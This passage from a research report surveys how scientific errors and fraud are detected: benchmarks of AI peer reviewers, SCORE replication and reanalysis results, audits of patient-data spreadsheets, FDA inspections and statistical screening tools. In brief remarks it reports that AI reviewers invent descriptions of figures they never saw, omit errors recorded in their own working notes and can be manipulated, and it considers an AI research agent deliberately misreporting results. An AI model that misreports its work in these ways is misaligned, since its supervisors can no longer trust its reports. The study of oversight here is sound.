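Researchers have begun to test AI reviewers in the same way. These are language models, or larger systems built around them, that read a paper and list its problems. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) planted errors in astrophysics and machine-learning preprints (papers posted online before peer review). *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) did the same with psychology papers, and *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) covered eight subject areas, from econometrics to genomics.

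Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, inserted contradictions into submissions to a machine-learning conference. *ProReviewer* (2026) used papers with one planted reasoning error each. Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*, used real errors that had led to corrections or retractions.

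| Test | Papers | Known errors | Share found by the best AI reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jayaram and colleagues | 26 in mathematics and computer science | 29, real | 89.7% |
| Zubeldia and colleagues | 15 in machine learning | 180, planted | 81.1% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Eight subject areas | Planted, in four categories | 71.6% |
| Litvak | 10 in psychology | 100, planted | 71% |
| Zubeldia and colleagues | 15 in astrophysics | 177, planted | 70.6% |
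| *ProReviewer* | 115 | 115, planted | 27% |
| Alharbi | 55 in machine learning | 145, planted | 25% |

The two low scores come from weaker models. Alharbi tested two older open-weight models, and ProReviewer is built on a small model. Most of the high scores come from models released in the first half of 2026, so newer models may well do better.

The best AI reviewers found 70% or more of the planted errors, while the *BMJ*'s reviewers found about 30%. Nobody gave people and AI systems the same papers, so these figures don't show that AI reviewers are more than twice as good. Many of the errors in the AI tests are contradictions between two passages, which a model can find by comparing them, whereas the *BMJ* errors mostly concerned how to run a trial. The models also caught nearly everything in the first version of Litvak's test, so Litvak made the errors subtler, and the 71% depends partly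 on how subtle they became.

The detection rate also depends on the reviewing model and its instructions. When Zubeldia and colleagues gave three leading models the same one-sentence request to review the astrophysics papers, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 found 60.5% of the errors and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11.9%. They also tested Claude Code, an Anthropic agent that can run programs. It found 28.8% of the errors with the one-sentence request, when it only read each paper and replied, and 61.0% with long, detailed instructions, when it wrote programs to check the calculations. Alharbi's models found 12.1% of the errors by default and 22.2% when told to cross-check the paper's claims.

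Access to evidence outside the paper sometimes helped. Zubeldia and colleagues planted some errors that misreported another paper's findings. In astrophysics, their own system, which had to retrieve and read the cited papers, caught 46.7% of these errors, and no other system caught more than 26.7%. Claude Code could also have retrieved the papers, but never did. In machine learning, retrieval gave no advantage, perhaps because the models had already learned the literature.

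AI reviewers sometimes introduce errors. About half of the reviews that Alharbi's models wrote from the text alone described figures the models had never received. ProReviewer's final review also omitted some planted errors that were in its working notes. A polished but unsound paper can mislead AI reviewers too, and Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Imitation* that these reviewers remain vulnerable to deliberate manipulation.

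### What every AI reviewer missed

Combining AI reviewers raises the detection rate. The best of the 11 systems in Litvak's test caught 71 of the 100 errors, but all 11 together caught 93. The best system in Nguyen and colleagues' test caught 71.6%, and the same review software running on six different models caught a combined 83.3%.

The remaining misses overlap far more than they would by chance. If Litvak's errors had all been equally hard to catch and the 11 systems had missed them independently, the chance that every system would miss a given error would have been about one in 6,500. In fact, all 11 missed the same seven out of 100. These correlated errors arose even though the systems came from several companies.

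All seven were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of changing it. For example, Litvak removed one paper's statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions. Without it, a reader can't rule out that the researchers reported only the outcomes that worked, but the paper contains no false sentence for a reviewer to find. Likewise, a reviewer who receives only an AI agent's paper can't see the failed runs in the agent's logs.

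### False alarms

A high detection rate is less useful if someone has to pick the real errors out of a long list of doubtful reports. GPT-5.5, the best system in Litvak's test, made 512 comments on ten papers. All 11 systems together made 3,641, or about 364 per paper, many presumably duplicates. Litvak did not check how many comments were correct. Tests that count only detected errors favour systems that report many problems. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which includes a test on 200 mostly mathematical preprints, acknowledges this problem. In that test, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reported about 15 problems per paper, while the other models reported between two and seven.

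Zubeldia and colleagues measured false alarms by running each system on unaltered papers and having other AI models and computer programs judge the problems it reported. For most systems, less than 10% were clearly false. But among reports of mathematical errors, 30% were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning.

Authors who have used such tools are less positive about their accuracy. Google offered its Paper Assistant Tool to authors before they submitted to two computer science conferences, STOC and ICML. Over 90% of survey respondents found the feedback very or mostly helpful, but only 56% at STOC and 65% at ICML said it was mostly or entirely factual. The two results don't contradict each other, because the tools differ, but a panel made up largely of AI models may also be too lenient.

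### Real errors

Planted errors may not resemble the ones scientists make. SPOT, a benchmark released in 2025, avoids this problem by collecting published papers with errors serious enough to lead to a correction or retraction. When the benchmark was released, the best model found 21.1% of these errors.

Jayaram and colleagues later tested Google's tool on the equation and proof errors in SPOT's mathematics and computer science papers. The tool splits a paper into sections and spends more computing power on the difficult ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 55.2% of the 29 errors in a single pass, and the tool, which uses the same model, found 89.7%. Models have improved a great deal since 2025, but the rise from 21.1% overstates the improvement because the original test had a stricter grader and covered more kinds of error, including duplicated figures.

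A benchmark of real errors can include only those that somebody has already found, so an AI reviewer could find 90% of them and still miss most of the errors that people miss. The conference trials offer some evidence about errors that the authors didn't know about. Of the authors who answered the survey, 11.6% at STOC and 35.4% at ICML said that the tool had found a significant gap in their theoretical results, meaning one that took more than an hour to fix. Those authors could check the tool's objections against their own proofs. But an author who invents data already knows about the fault, and nobody else can confirm it from the paper alone.

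## What replication and reanalysis reveal

Collecting new data or reanalyzing the original data can reveal some faults that no reader could find in a paper. The largest project to do both was SCORE (Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence), which began in 2019 with funding from DARPA, a research agency of the US Defense Department. Zimmer (2026) reported in The New York Times that DARPA hoped AI systems could learn to give scientific findings something like a credit score. SCORE needed checked findings to train and test such systems, so its researchers checked hundreds themselves.

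The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) describes a project that involved 865 researchers and sampled claims from 3,900 social and behavioural science papers published from 2009 to 2018. The Center, a nonprofit, coordinated much of the work. The main results appeared in *Nature* in April 2026 as three papers, on replicability, reproducibility and robustness.

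### Testing claims on new data

*Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) tested 274 claims from 164 papers. Some teams repeated the original experiment with new participants, and others tested the claim on existing data that the original study had not used. Other researchers reviewed each plan in advance. The typical replication had a large enough sample for a 99.6% chance of detecting an effect as big as the one first reported.

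About half of the papers (49.3%) replicated, meaning that the new result was statistically significant and showed the same pattern as the original. Replications found no significant effect for 40.4% of the papers and a significant effect with an opposing pattern for 9.7%.

The median effect, measured as a correlation (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one), also fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one measure that the other accounts for, so the typical effect explained about 6% of the variation in the original studies and about 1% in the replications.

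Some decline in effect size would occur even if every original author had been honest and careful, because SCORE tested only positive results. A study that overestimates an effect by luck is more likely to reach statistical significance than one that underestimates it, so any collection of positive results contains too many lucky overestimates, which replications tend not to repeat.

The 49% also depends on what counts as success. Tyner and colleagues applied 13 measures and got rates from 28.6% to 74.8%. The most generous measure pools the original data with the new data, so the original positive result counts towards its own confirmation. Under the strictest, a replication fails if its margin of error excludes the original effect, even when the new data clearly show a weaker effect of the same kind.

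Earlier projects had produced similar results. In the early 2010s, a team including Brian Nosek, who now heads the Center for Open Science, repeated 100 psychology studies and matched the original results 39% of the time. Zimmer reports that Nosek later worked with cancer biologists to repeat 50 experiments on animals and human cells, and fewer than half of the results held up.

Replication is too expensive to be a routine check. SCORE found 1,500 eligible papers, but teams started on only 198 and finished 164. They tended to choose studies they could afford to repeat, so the 49% may not apply to costlier research. Researchers also have little to gain from replicating other people's work. Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, failed to match the results of an AI paper, and a journal rejected the report for lack of novelty.

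### Repeating the analysis on the same data

Reproducing a result should be easier, since it requires no new data, but the original data are often missing. Olivia Miske and colleagues looked for the data behind 600 papers and found them for only 24%, according to *Can Published Findings Be Reproduced?* (2026), a press release about their study. For 20%, the authors had shared both the data and the analysis code.

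The researchers tested 143 papers. They reproduced 74% at least approximately and 54% precisely. The results varied greatly with what the analysts had to work with:

| What the analysts had | Reproduced at least approximately | Reproduced precisely |
|---|---|---|
| The authors' data and code | 91% | 77% |
| A dataset they had to rebuild from public sources | 38% | 11% |

Papers with shared data and code are easier to reproduce, so their higher success rate doesn't necessarily mean that their authors do more accurate work. An analyst who has both can run the program and compare the numbers. An analyst without them might have to download census records, work out which people the authors excluded and how they defined each variable, and write a new program, with only the published paper as a guide. If the numbers don't match, the original authors or the analyst may have made a mistake, or the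 paper may have left out a step. The 38% therefore doesn't mean that the other 62% of those papers were wrong.

The two groups of papers probably differed in other ways too. Political science and economics had much higher rates of data sharing and reproducibility than other fields, perhaps because their journals are more likely to require sharing and to check results before publication. Saunders's *Half the Building Is Still Standing* reports that data were available for 54% of the political science papers and 2.9% of the education papers. Careful authors may also be more willing to share, in which case their papers would have done better even if they hadn't shared their data. And studies that combine several public sources may involve more steps that can go wrong.

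Researchers could separate these explanations with an experiment. They could take papers with shared data and code, give both to half of the analysts, and have the other half rebuild the dataset. Since both groups would work on the same papers, any gap between them would come from access to the data and code. *Can Published Findings Be Reproduced?* acknowledges that nobody has yet established how much of the difference is due to sharing.

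A successful reproduction confirms only that a paper accurately reports its analysis. Running the original code on mislabelled or invented data will reproduce the wrong answer exactly, so the 91% of papers that passed may still contain such errors. About one paper in 11 failed even this test when the analysts had everything they needed. Abel Brodeur, an economist who runs a separate project that tests published research, told Zimmer that scientists make mistakes in formatting data and writing programs, and that some of the coding errors are "crazy".

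A failure is much more useful when the data and code are available, because an analyst can trace a wrong number to the line that produced it. A company can require its AI research agents to save both, whereas SCORE's researchers depended on what authors had chosen to keep and share. Among the journals SCORE sampled, the proportion that require authors to share data rose from 27% in 2018 to 52% in 2025.

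### Analysing the same data differently

Even an analysis without mistakes can give a result that depends on the analyst's choices. In a study of income and health, for example, one economist might leave out retired people and another might include them. For *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), Aczel and colleagues took one claim from each of 100 studies. They gave the original data for each claim to at least five independent analysts, who each decided how to test it.

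In 74% of the reanalyses, the analyst reached the same conclusion as the original study. Another 24% found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2% found the opposite effect. Effect sizes matched less often. Only 34% of the reanalyses came within 0.05 of the original Cohen's *d*, which measures the difference between two groups in standard deviations, and 57% came within 0.20.

These differences don't reveal whether the original authors did anything wrong. An author who tried ten analyses and published the most impressive one would probably have a fragile result, but so might an author who chose one reasonable analysis in advance and stuck to it. We would need a record of the analyses each author tried to tell the two apart.

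Language models can now do this kind of reanalysis. In *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences*, Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 the claims, papers and data from 180 SCORE studies. The model wrote and ran its own analysis of each study five times. It failed to produce a usable estimate for 11 studies. For the rest, it reached the original conclusion in 80% of cases and came within 0.05 of the original effect in 24%. For some of these studies, the original data were unavailable, so the model used data from a replication, which made a match less likely.

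In the 82 studies that people had also reanalysed, the model's conclusion matched the original in 95% of cases, and the human analysts' conclusion matched it in 83%. This doesn't make the model a better analyst, because Holtdirk and colleagues told it to test the specific claim using the paper, while the people may have pursued their own approaches. An analyst who stays close to the paper will agree with it more often, including when the paper is wrong. The model wasn't simply copying the paper's methods, though, because it recovered the original effect almost as often (22%) when it saw only the abstract.

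Measuring how well a model detects faults would take an experiment with errors planted in the data or code, since agreement with published results can't show it.

A paper that passes one of SCORE's tests may well fail another. *Assessments of Credibility in the Social and Behavioral Sciences*, by Abatayo and colleagues, compared the three kinds of test and found correlations of only 0.30, −0.04 and −0.23 between them. The correlation between reproducibility and robustness is probably unreliable, because SCORE chose papers for robustness testing partly by whether they had reproduced. This may also make the 74% too high an estimate for published research in general.

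### What a failed replication says about fraud

Replication is a poor test for fraud because an invented result can be true. If a researcher makes up patients in a trial of a drug that works and reports a benefit, a later trial will confirm it. Someone who wants to avoid suspicion has good reason to invent results that experts already expect, and these are more likely to replicate than surprising ones.

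Honest results fail to replicate for many reasons. The original finding may have been a fluke, or the replication may have missed a real effect by chance. The replicators may have made mistakes. The two studies may differ in a way nobody thought was important. Tyner and colleagues cite a 2009 study of American political behaviour that used President Obama to prompt a response. A team repeating it years later could use Obama again, the current president, or the leader of the participants' own country, and each choice might give a different result.

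SCORE's researchers attribute the failures to honest mistakes, incomplete reporting and small differences in method, according to Jones (2026), in *Score*. Those explanations are plausible, but the replicability paper did not investigate how the papers that failed differed from those that succeeded.

A failed replication is only weak evidence of fraud. In SCORE, about 51% of papers failed, which would be 510 out of 1,000. If 2% of those 1,000 papers, or 20, were fraudulent and all 20 failed to replicate, the chance that a failed paper was fraudulent would be 20 ÷ 510, or about 4%. Someone who investigated every failure would find all the fraud, but would also investigate 490 honest papers, or about 24 for each fraudulent one.

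The 2% is an assumption about papers, not Fanelli's estimate for scientists. A different assumption would change the answer, but a failed replication would still at most roughly double the chance of fraud. If *p* is the share of papers that are fraudulent, *f* the share of fraudulent papers that fail, and *F* the share of all papers that fail, the chance of fraud after a failure is *p* × *f* ÷ *F*. Since *f* can't exceed 1 and *F* is 0.51, that chance is at most 1.96 times *p*. If 14% of papers were fraudulent, close to Heathers's one in seven, a failure would raise the chance to at most about 27%.

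It will be lower if some fraudulent results replicate. The table keeps the 2% and the 51% fixed and varies how often fraudulent papers fail to replicate.

| Share of fraudulent papers that fail to replicate | Chance of fraud after a failure | Chance of fraud after a success |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3.9% | 0% |
| 70% | 2.7% | 1.2% |
| 51% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 30% | 1.2% | 2.9% |

In the third row, fraudulent papers fail to replicate as often as papers in general, so replication results don't help identify fraud. In the last row, the fabricators are good at guessing what is true, so a paper that replicates is more likely to be fraudulent than one that fails. Nobody knows which row is closest to reality, because nobody has tried to replicate a representative sample of fraudulent papers.

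Repeated failures by the same scientist are stronger evidence of fabrication. Suppose that 2% of scientists invent all their results, that none of those results replicate, and that honest scientists' results fail to replicate half the time. All five of an honest scientist's papers would fail only one time in 32, so a scientist whose five papers all fail has about a 40% chance of being a fabricator. But a scientist who uses an unreliable method in every study could also have five failures without inventing anything, so the real figure would be lower.

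A doctor or government deciding whether to rely on a finding may not care why it failed to replicate, but someone supervising an AI agent might care a great deal, because an agent that deliberately misreports one result may do so again. To find out whether the agent misreported a result deliberately, the supervisor would need to examine the records behind it.

### Predicting which papers will replicate

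If people or machines could predict which findings would replicate, researchers could spend their time and money on the doubtful ones. SCORE tested two ways of getting predictions from people. In Replication Markets, participants traded assets whose value depended on whether a claim replicated, and the price served as the prediction. In the repliCATS project, groups held structured discussions of each paper, and the organizers then combined the members' estimates.

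The Center for Open Science reports success rates of 76% and 78% for the two methods, compared with about 50% for tossing a coin. Each figure comes from the method's best-performing way of turning people's judgements into predictions. *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability*, by Mody and colleagues, gives typical figures of 73% for Replication Markets and 68% for repliCATS. All these figures are imprecise because the researchers could check the predictions against only 37 replications. The margin of error on the 73% is about 14 percentage points either way.

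None of SCORE's three automated methods was consistently effective. They included a market in which software agents traded, and systems that analysed a paper's features and the structure of its argument. In *Innovations In Machine Assessment Of Replicability*, Rajtmajer and colleagues report that the systems' scores modestly resembled human judgements but did not separate the claims that replicated from those that didn't.

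Newer systems do better. In 2025 the Center for Open Science launched a public competition in which teams could use any automated method to estimate the probability that each claim would replicate. The organizers scored the estimates with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, counting a successful replication as 1 and a failure as 0. An estimate of 80% scores 0.04 if the claim replicates and 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and answering 50% every time gives a score of 0.25.

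*Predicting Replicability Challenge* (2025), a preprint from the Center for Open Science, describes two rounds in which teams predicted whether research claims would replicate. In the first, ten teams assessed 132 claims and none beat a score of 0.25. In the second, all 15 teams beat it on a new set of 130 claims, and median accuracy rose from 51% to 63%. According to the preprint, the best models matched or outperformed earlier attempts to predict these claims, depending on the comparison. Part of the improvement between rounds may have come from extra training data, because the organizers gave the second-round teams the outcomes of the first round.

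The third round, in 2026, was less encouraging. Only eight of the 15 teams beat 0.25, even though the Center for Open Science counted only each team's best set of predictions. The systems could still distinguish stronger claims from weaker ones. Of the claims they rated in the top fifth, 61% replicated, compared with 29% in the bottom fifth. But the claims they rated highest replicated much less often than they predicted.

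With only 41 claims, some of the decline may be due to chance. The claims also came from a different project, on health behaviour. In that project 46% replicated, compared with 52% and 55% in the earlier rounds, and the teams may have expected the old rate to continue. After the second round, the Center for Open Science had said that automated prediction would need to score consistently below 0.20 to be a viable way of evaluating research.

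A system trained on human papers may do even worse on papers by AI agents, which could fail for different reasons. Even a perfect prediction of whether a result will replicate would reveal fraud no better than the replication itself.

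## Audits and forensic checks of raw data

An audit can catch faults that no reader of the paper could see, without anyone repeating the study. The best-known evidence on how much raw data helps comes from the medical journal *Anaesthesia*, where one editor spent three years checking submitted trials.

### What the spreadsheets revealed

In *False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia*, Carlisle (2020) assessed 526 randomized trials submitted to the journal between February 2017 and March 2020. He found false data in 67 (44%) of the 153 trials for which he had a spreadsheet of individual patient data, but in only six (2%) of the 373 for which he did not. He called a trial a "zombie" if its false data were bad enough that he would have expected a retraction had they been discovered after publication. There were 40 zombies (26%) among the trials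 with spreadsheets and three (1%) among the rest.

A spreadsheet contains much more data to check than a paper does. A typical paper reports averages for about five measurements taken before treatment, while the median spreadsheet had 4,559 cells. Carlisle coloured the cells by value so that repeated and extreme numbers stood out, then looked for repeated sequences. He sometimes deleted the digits before the decimal point, which can expose a copied column where someone changed only the whole numbers. He also counted how often each final digit appeared, recalculated the averages and statistical tests, and compared the results with the manuscript and the authors' earlier papers.

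In one trial, the columns for one group of patients contained repeated sequences of numbers. The authors said that an uncredited medical student had made up the data. Three other trials by a single team included some of the same patients, but with a different age, height or weight in each. Carlisle noticed this only when he compared the three spreadsheets.

Readers can occasionally detect fabrication from a manuscript without seeing any patient data. One trial reported 32 patient counts, such as 26 out of 100 patients with no nausea, and all 32 were even. If each count were independent and equally likely to be odd or even, the chance of this would be one in 2³², or about one in four billion. Outcomes in the same patients are related, so the true chance is higher, but the pattern is still hard to explain innocently. Duplicating every patient's data would produce it, because that would double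 every count.

### Whose data the journal requested

Part of the gap between 44% and 2% comes from how the journal chose trials to examine. At first it asked for patient data only when something looked wrong, such as copied text, implausible results or an author with a history of false data. In early 2019 it began asking routinely for data on trials from the countries that submitted the most manuscripts: Egypt, mainland China, India, Iran, Japan, South Korea and Turkey. *Risk of bias and problematic trials* (Bramley, Hulman and Wanstall, 2024) reports that the journal also asked for data on every trial it had provisionally accepted. The 153 trials were therefore not a random sample, and the other 373 may have contained less false data.

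The change of policy allows a fairer comparison, between all the trials in each period, whether or not the journal had their data.

| | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Trials submitted | 314 | 212 |
| Trials with patient data | 16 (5%) | 137 (65%) |
| Trials in which Carlisle found false data | 12 (4%) | 61 (29%) |
| Zombie trials | 8 (3%) | 35 (17%) |

The seven countries supplied about 59% of the trials in both periods, so the rise probably doesn't reflect a large change in where the trials came from, although China's share grew from 15% to 23%. If false data were as common in the first period as in the second, about 90 of the 314 earlier trials had them. Carlisle found 12, which would give a detection rate of about 13% for a system that relied mostly on manuscripts. The true rate would be lower if he missed some false data in the second period, as he believes he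 did.

This estimate depends on one person's judgement. Carlisle acknowledges that the categories record his opinion, and that he was readier to call a trial a zombie if its authors had already submitted one. Ioannidis (2020) points out in an accompanying editorial, *Hundreds of thousands of zombie randomised trials circulate among us*, that the study did not measure how often two assessors would agree. The study also included no spreadsheets known to be genuine, so it could not show how often Carlisle would see signs of fabrication in honest data.

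"False" also covers honest error. Carlisle's definition includes impossible values and incorrect calculations as well as duplicated data. In two of the trials with false data, the journal concluded that the errors were minor and unintentional, helped the authors correct them, and published the papers. Even a zombie trial could result from incompetence rather than dishonesty. Neither the 44% nor the 26% is therefore a fraud rate, though other authors have treated the 26% as one. *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* gives the 26% as the share of trials with fabricated data, and *Transparency, bias, and reproducibility across science* puts the share of zombies at 30% to 40%.

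Carlisle's figures by country suggest that lesser faults are widespread. After the policy change, he examined spreadsheets for 29 trials from outside the seven countries. About four in ten contained false data, but only one was a zombie, compared with 34 of the 108 from the seven countries. Researchers elsewhere may fabricate less, or they may hide it better. Carlisle also wonders whether he was more suspicious of trials from China and Egypt.

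Ioannidis applied the rates from the seven countries to the numbers of trials registered there, allowed for unregistered trials, and concluded that 100,000 to 200,000 zombie trials may exist in those countries alone. Data from one journal in one specialty are weak support for such a broad estimate. For example, the rate of false data for Egypt was 100%, based on only seven trials.

### What a spreadsheet can still hide

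Ioannidis thinks Carlisle's rates are probably too low for the 153 trials themselves, because most of the trials Carlisle called zombies had blatant problems, and a more skilful fabricator would have escaped notice.

Carlisle also missed some of the cruder cases at first. He noticed the medical student's repeated sequences only on the fourth revision of the paper. In 2019 *Anaesthesia* published a trial after five revisions, then asked for the data the same month. Carlisle found copied segments in the 536-row spreadsheet only when he sorted the patients by age, height and weight. He spent more than 24 hours on that spreadsheet, and told Ioannidis that the average was about three hours.

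Requesting data only for suspicious-looking papers could save editors time, but it favours careful fabricators. In *No raw data, no science*, the editor of another journal describes requesting raw data only for manuscripts whose results looked "too beautiful to be true". The editor never saw the data for the other manuscripts, about 140 of 180.

Bramley and colleagues looked for other ways to recognize the bad trials. They studied 209 of the trials from the second period and used Carlisle's original judgements, so their work is not an independent check on him. The journal had patient data for all 35 trials in his zombie category. These trials had fewer authors than the others (a median of five against seven), and the authors submitted them sooner after recruiting their last patient. But the differences were too small to identify individual zombie trials. Nearly all the trials in both groups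 were on a public register, and the zombie trials were no more likely than the less seriously flawed trials to score badly on a standard checklist for bias.

*Ask, and it shall be given you* (Bramley, 2025) reports that the journal *Anaesthesia* requested patient data for 68 trials over nine months in 2023 and 2024 and received it for 59. Authors have more reason to cooperate with an editor who is deciding whether to publish their paper than with a stranger who writes years later. Before anyone examined the data, the request also led authors to report errors in six of the manuscripts and another group to withdraw its paper without sending any data.

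### Official inspections

Carlisle could check whether a spreadsheet looked genuine, but not whether the patients existed. Inspectors from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves drugs for sale, can visit the hospital and compare its records with the data the researchers reported.

The FDA classifies each inspection as calling for no action, voluntary action by the researcher, or official action by the agency. *U.S. Food and Drug Administration inspections of clinical investigators* (2014) covers 9,481 inspections from 1977 to 2009, of which 3.9% led to official action. More recent rates are similar or lower. In fiscal year 2024, the FDA classified 15 of 609 inspections of clinical investigators (2.5%) as calling for official action, according to its *Bioresearch Monitoring (BIMO) Fiscal Year 2024 Metrics*.

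These rates are so far below Carlisle's 44% partly because the threshold is different. Most of the inspections from 1977 to 2009 were routine data audits, and inspectors found no deficiency in only 11% of those. These inspections therefore suggest that almost all research sites have faults or that very few do, depending on how serious a fault has to be to count. People who run trials for drug companies may also be less inclined than other researchers to invent data, because they know that an inspector may come and the company usually monitors their work.

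Most serious violations don't involve fraud. Researchers may, for example, have enrolled ineligible patients or failed to report side effects. Seife (2015), in *Research Misconduct Identified by the US Food and Drug Administration*, examined 57 published trials in which inspectors had found serious violations, and 22 (39%) involved falsification or the submission of false information. If the same share applied to the inspections of 2024, inspectors would have found false information in about 1% of them. This estimate is rough because Seife could study only cases that the FDA had documented in some detail.

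Other audits give rates in the same range. *Policing research misconduct* (O'Leary, 2015) cites routine FDA audits from 1977 to 1990 whose results are in line with Fanelli's estimate that about 2% of scientists have committed fraud. A US network of cancer hospitals audited each of its institutions every few years and checked the records of more than 2,300 patients. The auditors found two cases of scientific impropriety in 459 audits, or 0.4%.

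These rates don't describe science as a whole. They count inspections or researchers rather than papers, and they exclude any fraud that the inspectors missed. The FDA also doesn't choose sites at random. Its reviewers usually pick three to five investigators for each drug application, according to *Clinical Research*, a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO). If reviewers pick the riskiest sites, the rate would be higher than in a random sample. There is little to compare these rates with outside medicine. External audits are "almost unheard of in psychological science", according to *Raising the value of research studies in psychological science*.

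An audit is also less reliable if the people being inspected control the records. Some FDA inspectors told the GAO that remote document reviews during the COVID-19 pandemic gave sites time to edit or create documents between a request and the reply.

Statisticians can also look for fraud in a multi-centre trial by comparing each centre's data with data from the others. *Detection of Fraud in a Clinical Trial Using Unsupervised Statistical Monitoring* describes a computer analysis of ESPS2, a stroke-prevention trial in which one centre's investigator had committed fraud. The analysis found overwhelming evidence that this centre's data were inconsistent with those from the others, and it could have detected the problem early in the trial. But the test used a known case of fraud and data that had already been cleaned. Measurements of drug levels in blood samples had originally proved the fraud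 by showing that patients had not received the drugs as the protocol required.

### Faults that were found but not published

Seife's main finding is that only three of the 78 journal articles from the 57 trials mentioned the problems that the FDA had found. Seife also found no later corrections or retractions that acknowledged them. For 59 of the articles, the inspection had ended at least six months before publication, and the FDA usually gives researchers a written list of problems within a day of finishing an inspection.

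An article about a stem cell treatment for poor circulation in the legs reported that all the patients had noticed major improvement in the treated leg, but an FDA document recorded that one of them had a foot amputated two weeks after the treatment. In a trial of the blood thinner rivaroxaban, inspectors found such serious problems at eight of 16 sites that the FDA considered the whole study unreliable, but the articles about the trial don't mention this.

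A bad site does not always ruin a trial, because the other sites' data may be sound. But in a trial of apixaban, another blood thinner, one site in China had apparently altered patient records, and the reduction in deaths was no longer statistically significant without that site's patients.

Inspectors had detected violations in every one of these trials, because Seife selected them on that basis, so the 3 out of 78 is not a detection rate. The FDA typically excludes data from a site with violations when it judges a drug, so the inspections protected its own decisions, but doctors who read the journals knew nothing about them.

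Separating detection by inspectors from reporting in journals makes a large difference to the base rate. Suppose inspectors catch half of all falsified trials, and journals report the problem in 4% of those cases. Counting only the cases reported in journals would suggest that only 2% of falsified trials are detected, although inspectors caught 50%.

An agency can also downgrade its own inspectors' recommendations. Government Executive's *FDA clinical inspections are plummeting due to staffing issues* (2024) reports that FDA inspectors recommended regulatory action after about 3% of inspections from 2012 to 2020, and that the agency downgraded 60% of those recommendations. If every downgrade ruled out official action, only about 1.2% of inspections led to it. Some downgrades may have been right, since the agency has to validate each recommendation before it acts.

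Journals have a similar problem, because researchers whose trials *Anaesthesia* rejected could submit them elsewhere, and confidentiality rules made it hard for its editors to warn other journals. At least 15 of the 43 trials that Carlisle called zombies were later published, including the one that *Anaesthesia* itself published.

In 2012 researchers in South Korea submitted a trial to the journal *Anesthesia & Analgesia*, which asked Carlisle to check it. He found that the patient data did not match the summary, and the journal rejected it. The researchers then sent the trial to *Anaesthesia* with different patient data, but Carlisle recognized it and that journal rejected it too. A few months later a third journal published the second version unchanged. It retracted the paper only in 2017, after Carlisle had told the editor its history. Scientific American's *How a Data Detective Exposed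 Suspicious Medical Trials*, first published in *Nature* in 2019, describes the case.

### Checks that need only the published paper

For most published papers, nobody outside the original team has the raw data. Forensic screeners instead look for signs of fabrication or error in what the papers do include, such as images and statistics.

For *The Prevalence of Inappropriate Image Duplication in Biomedical Research Publications* (2016), Bik, Casadevall and Fang checked the images in 20,621 biomedical papers by eye. They found problematic duplication in 3.8% of the papers. At least half of those had features that suggested deliberate manipulation, such as a rotated or altered copy, so apparent manipulation affected about 2% of all the papers or slightly more. That figure covers only duplicated images and would not include an experiment faked with a new image.

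Other tools recompute a paper's statistics. Statcheck, developed by Michèle Nuijten of Tilburg University, scans psychology papers and checks whether each reported *p*-value (a measure of how surprising a result would be if there were no real effect) agrees with the other numbers reported beside it. The mismatches are usually typing errors. In the article that Scientific American republished, Nuijten says she does not want people to associate the tool with fraud.

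GRIM, which Nick Brown and James Heathers used to find suspect data, checks whether a reported average is arithmetically possible. Suppose 20 people rate their pain in whole numbers from 1 to 5, and a paper reports an average of 3.47. The 20 ratings must add up to a whole number. A total of 69 gives an average of 3.45 and a total of 70 gives 3.50, so 20 ratings cannot average 3.47. The discrepancy could still be innocent. If one person skipped the question, the other 19 ratings could add up to 66, and 66 ÷ 19 rounds to 3.47.

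The test gets weaker as studies get larger. With 20 people, only 20 of the 100 endings from .00 to .99 are possible, so someone who invents an average has about an 80% chance of choosing an impossible one. With 80 people the chance is about 20%, and with 100 or more the test can't detect any invented average reported to two decimal places. It also can't detect fabrication when someone invents the individual ratings and calculates the average correctly.

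Neither tool suits most medical trials, but Carlisle was already using a different method on them in 2012. When researchers assign patients to groups at random, the groups should start out similar in age, weight and so on, but not too similar. Carlisle's method combines these comparisons into a single probability for each trial. In 2017 he reported suspect data in 90 of more than 5,000 published trials. By 2019, journals had retracted at least ten of them and corrected six. The problem in one, a famous study of the Mediterranean diet, was a mistake in assigning participants, not fraud.

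Critics object that the method flags honest trials because it treats related measurements, such as height and weight, as independent. Proschan and Shaw (2020), in *Diagnosing fraudulent baseline data in clinical trials*, confirm that proving baseline data inconsistent with chance is extremely difficult without knowing how the measurements correlate. They suggest treating apparent inconsistencies as a reason to investigate further.

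In the *Anaesthesia* study, this method can be compared with an inspection of the spreadsheets. Of the 526 trials, 25 had a probability below 1%, where chance alone would produce about five. Carlisle found false data in 73 trials, but only 12 of those fell below that threshold. Used alone, the method would therefore have flagged about 16% of the trials with known false data, and Carlisle found nothing false in about half of the trials it would have flagged.

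### AI as a checker and as a forger

All these checks take time, and software can now do some of them on a large scale. *AI will soon be able to audit all published research*, by Kaurov and Oreskes, describes commercial services, including Imagetwin and Proofig, that scan millions of figures for duplication, manipulation and signs of AI generation. The Black Spatula Project uses AI models to look for errors in published mathematical proofs. Kaurov and Oreskes expect that a full audit of the literature would uncover some outright fraud and many more ordinary errors, but this is only a forecast. Most of what AI systems find in finished papers will be the kind of visible error they already find in tests with planted errors.

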